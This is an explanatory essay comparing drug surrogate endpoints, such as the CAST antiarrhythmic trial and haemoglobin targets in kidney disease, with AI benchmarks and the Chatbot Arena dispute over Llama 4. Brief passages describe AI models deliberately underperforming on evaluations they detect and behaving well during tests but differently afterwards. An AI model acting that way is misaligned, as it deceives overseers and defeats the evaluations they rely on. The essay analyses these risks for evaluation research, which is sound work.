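# Drug surrogate endpoints and AI evaluations: where the comparison breaks down

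## What surrogate endpoints are and why AI evaluations are compared with them

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value or the size of a tumour, that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of a hard outcome. A hard outcome is a result that matters in itself, which in medicine means death, illness or loss of function. Regulators have approved some drugs because they improved a surrogate, but later trials found that patients taking them did no better or died sooner.

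Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar measurement problem. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are tests they use to judge its ability or safety. An evaluation with a fixed set of tasks is called a benchmark. The hard outcome is the harm or benefit that follows when people use the model, which may be slow to appear, rare, or difficult to observe. A test score therefore serves as a surrogate endpoint, and several researchers now read the drug failures as warnings about AI testing. Those warnings may not carry over, because a language model differs from a drug in ways that affect how useful a test score is.

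Regulators accept surrogates mainly to save time, which can amount to years. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen for a fifth to die. A surrogate may also be cheaper or less invasive to measure. And where many patients will die of something else, an earlier event can give a more precise estimate of the drug's effect than survival would. Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, as *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) pointed out, but trials had amply shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug has to show only that the pressure falls.

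The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants traditional approval to drugs based on an "established" surrogate. It grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, and then expects further studies. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) counts 83 cancer uses for which the FDA approved drugs between 2009 and 2014, 55 of them based on a surrogate.

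### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Writers on surrogate failure often cite the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who survive a heart attack often have premature ventricular beats, extra contractions that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and survivors with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s cardiologists had drugs that suppressed the beats. Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives, though it seemed to follow, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out.

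In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), 27 centres began randomizing patients in June 1987 and aimed to enrol 4,400, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Participants had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms from them or none. Their mean age was 61 and 18 per cent were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

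Each patient first went through an open trial-and-error phase, in which doctors looked for one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) that suppressed the irregular beats picked up by a portable heart recorder. The *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 people had entered this phase by 30 March 1989 and that 1,727 of them, 75 per cent, had responded. Only the responders went on to the randomized comparison, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who was taking a placebo. This design favoured the surrogate, because everyone in the comparison had already shown the response that doctors wanted.

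When the safety board reviewed the interim figures in April 1989, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the institute stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count, after an average of ten months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
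|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

8.3 per cent of patients died on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Moricizine stayed in the trial for two more years and then failed too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the two phases, reports an excess of cardiac deaths in patients' first two weeks on moricizine.

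As the cardiologist Maloney (1989) explained in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the FDA had labelled encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, and doctors had gone on to prescribe them widely for benign premature beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the CAST results came out. Doctors therefore did a good part of the surrogate reasoning themselves, when they prescribed the drugs outside the terms of the approval. People sometimes simplify this into a story of regulators approving drugs on a surrogate, roughly as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) do in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

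CAST matters for the comparison with AI because the surrogate failed even though the drug could not respond to being measured. Flecainide has the same chemistry whether or not a recorder is running. It could not adapt to which heartbeats the investigators counted, and nobody reformulated it between recordings to improve the results.

### Tracking patients and tracking trials

Premature beats did predict death, but people misunderstood what that meant. Statisticians have since distinguished two properties that a surrogate may have.

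In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal test of a surrogate, which concerns patients within a trial. As Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe it, the surrogate should correlate highly with the true outcome, and adding it to a regression of the outcome on treatment should make the coefficient for treatment fall to zero. If *T* is treatment, *S* is the surrogate and *Y* is the outcome, the central condition is P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*). This means that among patients with the same surrogate value, the chance of each outcome is the same whether or not they got the drug.

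Trial-level surrogacy holds when, across trials of many treatments, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the hard outcome. To check this, researchers plot each randomized trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the hard outcome on the other, and see how closely the points follow a line. They usually summarize the fit with R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for.

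An invented example shows how the two can differ. Five trials each compare a different drug with placebo, and the surrogate is whether a blood marker returns to normal.

| Trial | Marker returns to normal, per 100 patients (drug / placebo) | Deaths per 1,000, in either arm (marker normal / not normal) | Deaths per 1,000 overall (drug / placebo) | Deaths averted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 20 | 50 / 150 | 120 / 130 | 10 |
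| B | 40 / 20 | 50 / 150 | 110 / 130 | 20 |
| C | 50 / 20 | 50 / 100 | 75 / 90 | 15 |
| D | 60 / 20 | 40 / 90 | 60 / 80 | 20 |
| E | 70 / 20 | 80 / 100 | 86 / 96 | 10 |

In every trial, patients whose marker returns to normal die less often, and patients with the same marker result die at the same rate whether or not they took the drug, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But the drug in trial E moves the marker five times as far as the drug in trial A and saves the same number of lives. Across the five trials, the correlation between the drug's effect on the marker and its effect on deaths is zero, because the strength of the link between marker and death differs from trial to trial. That difference can't be detected from a single trial.

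All five invented drugs help patients. If each also had a side effect that killed 12 in every 1,000 patients treated, by a route unrelated to the marker, Prentice's condition would fail, even though patients with a normal marker would still live longer in every trial. Drugs A and E would then kill more people than they save, while the other three would still do more good than harm. The size of a drug's effect on the marker would not show which group it belonged to.

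Some patients with operable breast cancer have no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery, a result called pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues report that, over 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who reached it had less than half the hazard of relapse, progression or death of those who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was 0.03, so a drug's effect on the rate of complete response barely predicted its effect on these later outcomes. In HER2-positive disease, however, time without relapse predicted survival well both for individual patients and across trials, with a trial-level R² of 0.85 over eight trials.

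Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict survival across patients but not across trials. The drug may act on survival directly, as in the side effect above. A hidden factor may affect both measurements. For example, a patient with a mild tumour tends to respond well and live long, whatever the drug does. Doctors also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients who don't have a complete response, patients on the drug with the lower response rate can survive as long as those on the other drug.

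### Four lessons from the drug record

Correlation does not show that moving the surrogate will move the outcome. As the statisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote, "a correlate does not a surrogate make" (quoted by Buyse and colleagues). CAST is the best-known example, but Ellenberg gives an older one from prostate cancer. High doses of the hormone diethylstilbestrol shrank tumours and delayed the disease, but patients on a low dose or placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Surrogates can also fail to show a real benefit. Interferon gamma protected people with a rare immune disorder from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that doctors had expected it to work through, so relying on those markers would have meant rejecting a good drug.

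A surrogate valid for one class of drugs may fail for another. Ellenberg argues that if two drugs interrupt a disease at different points, a measurement taken along the way may not reflect both equally well. The evidence for a surrogate therefore applies only within an intervention class, meaning a group of similar treatments. Even within a class, a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, time without tumour growth once predicted survival effects almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 over ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46 for the same measure. Buyse and colleagues offer this as an example of what can happen once doctors have more effective treatments to give after the tumour grows again.

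A drug approved on a surrogate needs follow-up on the hard outcome, but often does not get it. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 cancer drugs that reached the market on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, five had improved survival in a randomized trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was unknown. Only one of the 18 had improved quality of life. The system sometimes works as designed, although most of these drugs stayed on sale. Bevacizumab won approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it held back tumour growth for an extra 5.9 months. Later trials found more toxicity and no gain in survival or quality of life, and the authorization for that use ended in 2011.

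Small trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 500 people has about a 60 per cent chance of recording no such death. The pilot study for CAST split 500 patients among five treatment groups and was too small to detect an effect on mortality. But CAST illustrates this lesson less well than the others, because the harm was not rare. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the manufacturers' earlier data covered more than 3,000 patients, over four times as many as took the two drugs in CAST, and gave no sign of the danger. They credit the randomized comparison with placebo for revealing it. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a still earlier trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which nine of 48 treated patients died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Its investigators called the drug an effective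 antiarrhythmic and added that they had not designed the study to assess survival. Treating deaths as the main result would have revealed the harm, even with only 95 patients.

### How the comparison reached AI

Some AI researchers take medicine's institutions as a model for testing. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point to the FDA, along with car and aviation safety, as examples of what AI testing lacks. They want tests that track real-world performance, measurements that researchers keep revising, and permanent bodies with enough money to do this work. They also stress reporting after release. A US vaccine database, for example, helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI has little reporting of this kind, and its tests before release mostly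 ignore how people interact with the system. By December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations took account of such interaction.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, come closer to a drug-style approval process. They propose testing medical language models in stages modelled on the phases of a clinical trial, with a public register of trials, and they cite the literature on surrogate outcomes. Their main example is a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues. Language models given complete written cases identified the patient's condition 95 per cent of the time. When members of the public consulted the same kind of system about a case, the figure was 34 per cent, no better than for people without it. In Raman and colleagues' analysis of this drop, replacing doctors' questions with patients'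 own lowers the score to 83 per cent, and letting the conversation run over several turns lowers it to 64. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what users do with the answers, which no benchmark can observe. This breakdown comes from one study and, as they acknowledge, may not hold elsewhere.

A fall from 95 to 34 is alarming, but it is not quite a surrogate failure in the trial-level sense, because a benchmark could overstate real performance by 61 points and still rank two versions of a model correctly. Another example fits the drug pattern better. Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers' opinion of their notes served as a surrogate for better care. They preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, but the testing was no better targeted.

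Other papers from 2026 take up the statistics. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) draws on early drug trials, including those of thalidomide, to argue that a clean safety test supports a claim only in proportion to the test's power to detect harm. She adds a condition from surrogate theory, that a proxy must predict the hard endpoint in the target population. That condition is necessary, but CAST shows it is not enough, because premature beats did predict death in the population that the trial enrolled. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) also borrows the vocabulary of surrogate endpoints. It examines what a score for an AI system's working process adds to knowledge of its final result, and cites Prentice as well as Fleming and DeMets.

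The closest application of the surrogate-endpoint framework to AI evaluations is *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), from the music-streaming company Spotify. Schultzberg treats a change to an AI product like a clinical trial and asks whether the change's effect on a test score predicts its effect on users. He observes that developers usually check whether an automatic grader agrees with human graders on single answers, or whether a benchmark ranks different models as people would. Neither check connects a change in the score with a change in the outcome. He also proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other, so even a very careful check of the grader cannot settle whether a change is safe to release.

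(AI models also serve as surrogates inside drug trials. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) discusses that practice, including a system for reading liver samples that the FDA has accepted for use in trials. There the product under test is still a drug.)

### Three differences, and Goodhart's law

Drugs and AI models differ in at least three respects that could change what the drug failures teach.

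AI developers optimize against the test. They can apply optimization pressure, which means repeatedly choosing or adjusting a product to improve a measured score, at every stage from training a model to deciding which version to release. Kaur notes that models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. At first glance, this makes AI scores less trustworthy than drug surrogates.

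AI systems also change much faster than drugs. CAST took almost two years to produce a result on encainide and flecainide, but the result still applied to the drugs patients were taking. Weidinger and colleagues describe a field that expects its benchmarks to lose most of their usefulness within months. A surrogate's record on last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. The same problem arises in colorectal cancer, but more slowly. Rapid change also provides many more comparisons for testing whether a score predicts anything than the eight or twelve trials Buyse and colleagues had.

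AI evaluations are easier and cheaper to repeat than clinical trials. A developer can put the same model through the same test again, or through a thousand variations of it, whereas no one could rerun CAST on the same patients. Repetition still takes money and computing time. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of processor time. Repetition reduces random error, but it does much less for a score that is wrong in a consistent direction. Schultzberg warns that adding tasks to a test with a biased grader only makes the biased estimate more precise.

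Research on how optimization affects a measure often refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four forms of the effect.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores on an imperfect measure also chooses good luck. The best of a hundred pupils on one exam will usually do somewhat worse on the next.
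- Extremal: pushing a measure to extreme values leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- Causal: intervening on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal, breaks the connection between them. A teacher who alters the grades raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
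- Adversarial: somebody with other goals acts on the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss CAST, but by their definitions it belongs mainly with the causal form. Maloney traces premature beats after a heart attack to abnormal tissue and electrical conduction in the injured heart. If that damage also causes sudden death, a drug can suppress the beats without reducing the risk of death. This explains why the drugs had no benefit, but not why more patients died taking them. The extra deaths require a direct effect of the drug on the heart, because changing a measure does not by itself cause that kind of harm. The regressional form may also have played a small part, since doctors chose each patient's drug by its result on a recording and premature beats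 vary from day to day, but such chance variation cannot more than double a death rate. The adversarial form is absent. The closest thing to it was the advertising, which Maloney accused of playing down the drugs' tendency to provoke arrhythmias, but this affected how many people took the drugs, not what the heart recorders detected.

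## Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease: people who optimized a biomarker

People can optimize drug treatment against a biomarker, much as they can optimize an AI model against an evaluation. The molecule doesn't change, but doctors can adjust the dose until a blood test gives the number they want. Kidney specialists did this for about two decades with haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Large randomized trials later found that raising haemoglobin towards normal did little for patients and harmed some of them.

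Healthy kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red cells. Failing kidneys produce too little, so patients become anaemic. Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), such as epoetin and darbepoetin, replace the missing hormone. In early studies, severely anaemic dialysis patients who took ESAs needed fewer transfusions and reported a better quality of life, as Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009) recount in *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease*. Observational studies also found that patients with lower haemoglobin had more heart and kidney trouble. Doctors began treating milder anaemia too, and belief in the benefits became so strong that researchers running major trials considered a placebo group unnecessary or even unethical.

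Doctors optimized the surrogate one patient at a time, by measuring haemoglobin, raising or lowering the drug dose, and measuring again. The target range also rose. The FDA's labelled range was 10 to 12 grams per decilitre from 1994, the US National Kidney Foundation's guideline was 11 to 12 by the end of that decade, and a 2006 update raised the upper limit to 13. Average haemoglobin in American patients rose year after year.

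### Three trials of higher targets

*The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients* (Schwab, Bolton and colleagues, 1998) reported the Normal Hematocrit Study, which enrolled dialysis patients with heart disease. The study set targets for haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, which is roughly three times the haemoglobin figure. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reported the CHOIR trial, which tested two haemoglobin targets in patients not yet on dialysis. TREAT, a trial by Pfeffer and colleagues, also enrolled patients not on dialysis, all of them with diabetes. Unlike the other two trials, it included a placebo group.

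In the table, a relative risk above 1 means more deaths and cardiovascular events among patients with the higher target.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target / comparison | Relative risk of the main outcome (published interval) | Harms that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit Study (1998) | 1,233 | Haematocrit 42% / 30% | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) | Deaths: 183 / 150 |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 | Haemoglobin 13.5 / 11.3 g/dl | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) | Serious heart failure: 11.2% / 7.4% |
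| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 | Haemoglobin 13 g/dl / placebo, with the drug only below 9 | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) | Strokes: 101 / 53; clots in veins: 41 / 23 |

The 1998 result looked inconclusive because the published interval included 1. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the article with the report filed at the FDA in 1996 and found that the result should have caused more alarm. The investigators had widened the interval to allow for interim looks at the data, without making clear by how much. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for the main outcome ran from 1.06 to 1.56. The risk of death had risen by 27 per cent, with an interval that also excluded 1. The article based its report of better physical function on a comparison of patients by the haemoglobin they had reached. When Coyne compared the groups as randomized, physical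 function was no better on the higher target.

Schwab and colleagues also found that patients with higher haematocrits were less likely to die within each group, even though more patients died in the group with the higher target. An invented example shows how both can be true. Half the patients in each group are robust and half are frail. On the low target, the robust patients reach a haematocrit of 33 and 10 per cent die, while the frail ones reach 28 and 30 per cent die. On the high target, the robust patients reach 42 and 14 per cent die, while the frail ones reach 35 and 36 per cent die. Overall mortality is therefore 20 per cent on the low target and 25 per cent on the high one. A doctor who saw only patients on the high target would notice that those with higher haematocrits died less often, and might well conclude that the high target was working.

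CHOIR's investigators had expected the higher target to prevent deaths and cardiovascular events. Instead, 17.5 per cent of patients on it died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 13.5 per cent on the lower one. Quality of life improved about equally in the two groups. But the trial stopped early, after a median follow-up of 16 months, and 38 per cent of patients had withdrawn without having one of these events. None of the four kinds of event differed significantly between the groups on its own. More patients in the high-target group had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* cites critics who added that the group's heart failure was more severe from the start.

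TREAT was larger and ran longer than CHOIR. Patients on darbepoetin had a median haemoglobin of 12.5, compared with 10.6 on placebo, so the drug clearly raised the surrogate. It did not reduce deaths, heart attacks or kidney failure, and it nearly doubled strokes. That harm had not shown up in CHOIR, where each group had 12 strokes. Patients on darbepoetin reported slightly less fatigue. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 97 fewer had a transfusion and about 24 more had a stroke. Some patients might accept that exchange, but they could not have learned about it from their haemoglobin readings alone.

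The harm varied from trial to trial, and deaths did not increase significantly in TREAT. Taken together, the trials are still strong evidence against near-normal targets. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) describes a meta-analysis of the 1998 trial and eight later ones, in which higher targets were associated with more deaths and more clotting and vascular events.

### The target, the dose or the patient

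These trials did not establish what caused the harm, because patients with higher targets had more haemoglobin but also received much more of the drug. Under the protocol in the appendix to CHOIR, by Singh and colleagues, every patient started on 10,000 units of epoetin a week, and doctors then adjusted the dose according to haemoglobin readings, up to a maximum of 20,000. The high-target group needed an average of 11,215 units, nearly twice as much as the other group, yet reached a mean haemoglobin of only 12.6, below the target of 13.5. In the 1998 trial, according to Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis*, the high-target patients needed about three times their earlier dose.

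A high haemoglobin level might itself be harmful, since blood with more red cells is thicker. Large doses of an ESA might also raise blood pressure, damage the lining of blood vessels or promote clotting, regardless of the haemoglobin level. Or the patients who respond poorly to the drug, and so are given larger doses, may be sicker to begin with, in which case a large dose is mainly a sign of illness.

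Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008) reexamined CHOIR's data in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*. After four months, more patients in the high-target group had missed their target and were on high doses. Missing the target and being on a high dose were each associated with worse outcomes, and the association with high doses remained after statistical adjustment. Among patients who had reached their assigned target, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. But reaching 13.5 is harder than reaching 11.3, so the patients who managed it were probably healthier to begin with. Comparing only patients who reached their targets loses the protection against this bias that randomization gave.

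Other evidence points to illness as the cause of the deaths. *Should we reconsider iron administration based on prevailing ferritin and hepcidin concentrations?* cites a reanalysis of the 1998 trial in which poor response to epoetin predicted death within a year in the high-target group. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent resistance and mortality in hemodialysis and peritoneal dialysis patients* found that poor responders also died more often from causes other than heart disease and stroke, which the drug's supposed effects on blood vessels and clotting would not readily explain. *Mortality in dialysis patients may not be associated with ESA dose*, a two-year observational study, casts doubt on the dose as the cause.

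Illness alone cannot explain the randomized results, however, because random assignment should have put about as many poor responders in each group. If poor responders matter, it is probably because a higher target led doctors to keep raising their doses. The combination of poor response and rising doses seems the most likely explanation, though most of the evidence for it comes from non-randomized comparisons.

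The obvious experiment is to fix the dose and let haemoglobin vary. Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues (2017) tried this at 41 Italian dialysis centres in *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia*. They assigned patients to 4,000 or 18,000 units of epoetin a week, or the equivalent. For safety, doctors were to change the dose by a quarter whenever haemoglobin left the range from 9.5 to 12.5. After a year, the average doses had converged to 8,770 and 10,337 units, and mean haemoglobin was 11.2 in both groups. Only 147 of the 656 patients were still on their assigned dose. The relative risk of death or a cardiovascular event was 0.95, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.37, too wide to show whether the dose affected that risk. Saglimbene and colleagues concluded that haemoglobin targets may be so entrenched that a trial of dose is no longer possible.

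A more recent analysis, *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients*, used British medical records to imitate a trial of different targets with a cap on the dose. It covered 8,628 patients and left out those with marked resistance to the drug. Compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5, the relative risk of death was 0.92 for a target of 10.5 to 12.5 and 1.20 for a target of 12.5 to 14.5. Both intervals included 1. This fits the view that a moderate target is safe when doctors control the dose, but it can't rule out harm from the highest target even when the dose is capped.

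The trials can help a doctor choose a target even though the mechanism is unsettled, because they tested the whole policy, including the doses that patients needed. The dispute also shows the limits of relying on a haemoglobin reading alone, since two patients can both have a haemoglobin of 12 when one reached it on a small dose and the other on four times as much.

### What Medicare paid for

American clinics also had a financial reason to give more of the drug. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, covers most dialysis patients whatever their age. Before 2011 it paid clinics a set amount for each dialysis session and paid separately for ESAs by the quantity given. Clinics that could buy epoetin for less than Medicare's rate made a profit on every extra unit they gave. Higher haemoglobin targets gave them a medical justification for using more.

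In January 2011 Medicare began to include these drugs in a single bundled payment for each dialysis session, so an extra unit of epoetin now cost the clinic money. In June the FDA dropped the old haemoglobin range of 10 to 12 from the label and advised doctors to use the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions. The label also warned against using ESAs to keep haemoglobin above 11 (Saglimbene and colleagues). By then there was little case for the higher targets. *The New FDA Labeling for ESA* (Manns and Tonelli, 2012) reports that in the trials, aiming for near-normal haemoglobin had brought no clinical improvement beyond a small reduction in transfusions.

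Doses in American dialysis clinics fell steeply over the next few years, and average haemoglobin fell too. It is hard to tell how much of this the payment reform caused, because the new label followed it by only five months and TREAT had appeared little more than a year before. Practice outside the United States suggests that money was only part of the cause. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* records that British guidelines lowered their target to between 10 and 12 after the trials, without any change in Medicare's rules to prompt them. In Saglimbene and colleagues' trial of fixed doses, the Italian doctors, most of them in public hospitals, still steered patients back to the usual haemoglobin. Medicare's old system probably strengthened a habit that doctors already had. The new one removed the reward for overtreatment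 but let clinics save money by undertreating, and neither system based payment for these drugs on whether patients lived longer or felt better.

### Selected compounds and evolved resistance

Drug companies also optimize biomarkers before a drug reaches the clinic. A company can screen many compounds, develop the ones that move a biomarker most, and choose that biomarker as the main endpoint of its trials. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, won approval in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that followed 4,447 patients for about six years. The trial found no cardiovascular benefit from adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment, and patients who took it had more hospital stays for heart failure.

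Ciani and colleagues also report that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate the benefit of treatments by more than 40 per cent. This figure comes from a ratio of odds ratios, which was 1.46 after adjustment. If treatment typically appeared to multiply the odds of a good result by 1.5 in trials measuring a hard outcome, it would appear to multiply them by about 2.2 in comparable surrogate trials.

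This figure is unsuitable as a standard discount for individual drugs. Its confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true excess could be anywhere from 5 to 104 per cent. It also comes from comparing different trials, whereas the cleanest test would compare the surrogate and the hard outcome for the same treatments. Some of the gap may be harmless. A good blood-pressure drug can bring most patients' pressure under control while preventing strokes in only a few of them, because most would never have had a stroke. The larger surrogate effect misleads only readers who mistake it for the effect on strokes. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the excess comes from companies choosing favourable compounds and endpoints.

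Resistance is another kind of pressure, and here the disease adapts. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Cancer drugs can do the same to tumour cells, so a tumour may shrink on a scan and then grow back from the cells that survived. The early measurement was accurate, but it stopped predicting the patient's outcome.

In these cases the cells adapt to the drug, not to the scan. But evolution can also favour organisms that a test misses. Many rapid malaria tests detect a protein called HRP2, and some malaria parasites have lost the gene for it. Where health workers treat only people who test positive, parasites without the protein are more likely to escape treatment and spread. These tests diagnose infection and are not surrogate endpoints for a drug, but the example is closer to AI than anything in CAST because the parasites benefit from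 being missed by the test.

Like AI developers, the people in these cases try to improve a score, and sometimes they earn more by doing so. Kidney doctors could adjust only the dose, but that was enough to stop haemoglobin from tracking patients' health. Developers can alter almost everything about how a model behaves, which gives them many more ways to raise a score without improving the outcome, so the problem is probably worse for AI than the drug record suggests.

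The resemblance to AI ends if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Epoetin, like flecainide, acts the same way inside a trial as outside it, so randomized trials could expose the failure of haemoglobin targets. A malaria parasite without HRP2 also lacks it whether or not anyone is testing. But a model that can detect a test could in principle behave well during it and differently afterwards. Even a randomized trial could then miss the problem, if the model detected the trial.

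## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing the variant that scores best

A test score can mislead even when the model cannot recognize the test. If a developer tests many variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high, because it probably reflects luck as well as ability. This concern led to a dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 that ranks AI models by users' votes. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena.

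A visitor to Arena types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena claims more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a logarithmic scale used for chess ratings. On that scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and 400 points means about 91 per cent. Arena can also rank two models that have never been paired, using their results against shared opponents.

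These votes are surrogates, like the health workers' opinions of their notes in Abaluck and colleagues' study. People choose the answer that looks better to them, often before they know whether the advice works.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The model Meta released was a different version, though many users assumed it was the same one. Users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

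The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The operators complained that Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. According to AINews, Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimized this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the leaderboard did not expressly forbid customized models, and that Meta had submitted this one with "Experimental" in its name.

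On Chatbot Arena, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be a company that ran its trial on one formulation and sold another. Patients would learn little about the drug they were taking, even from a sound trial.

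### Private variants and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies. The paper drew on about two million contests and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford.

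The leaderboard's public data leave out contests involving private models, so the team collected 5,800 contests itself between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes give wrong answers about their origins. But the leaderboard's operators acknowledged helping Meta test Llama 4 before release, in a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The team could not see the private variants' scores, so it could not tell whether Meta published the best of the 27.

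Testing on the leaderboard also gives developers data, because they can collect the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. These prompts are useful for preparing models for later contests because some recur, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

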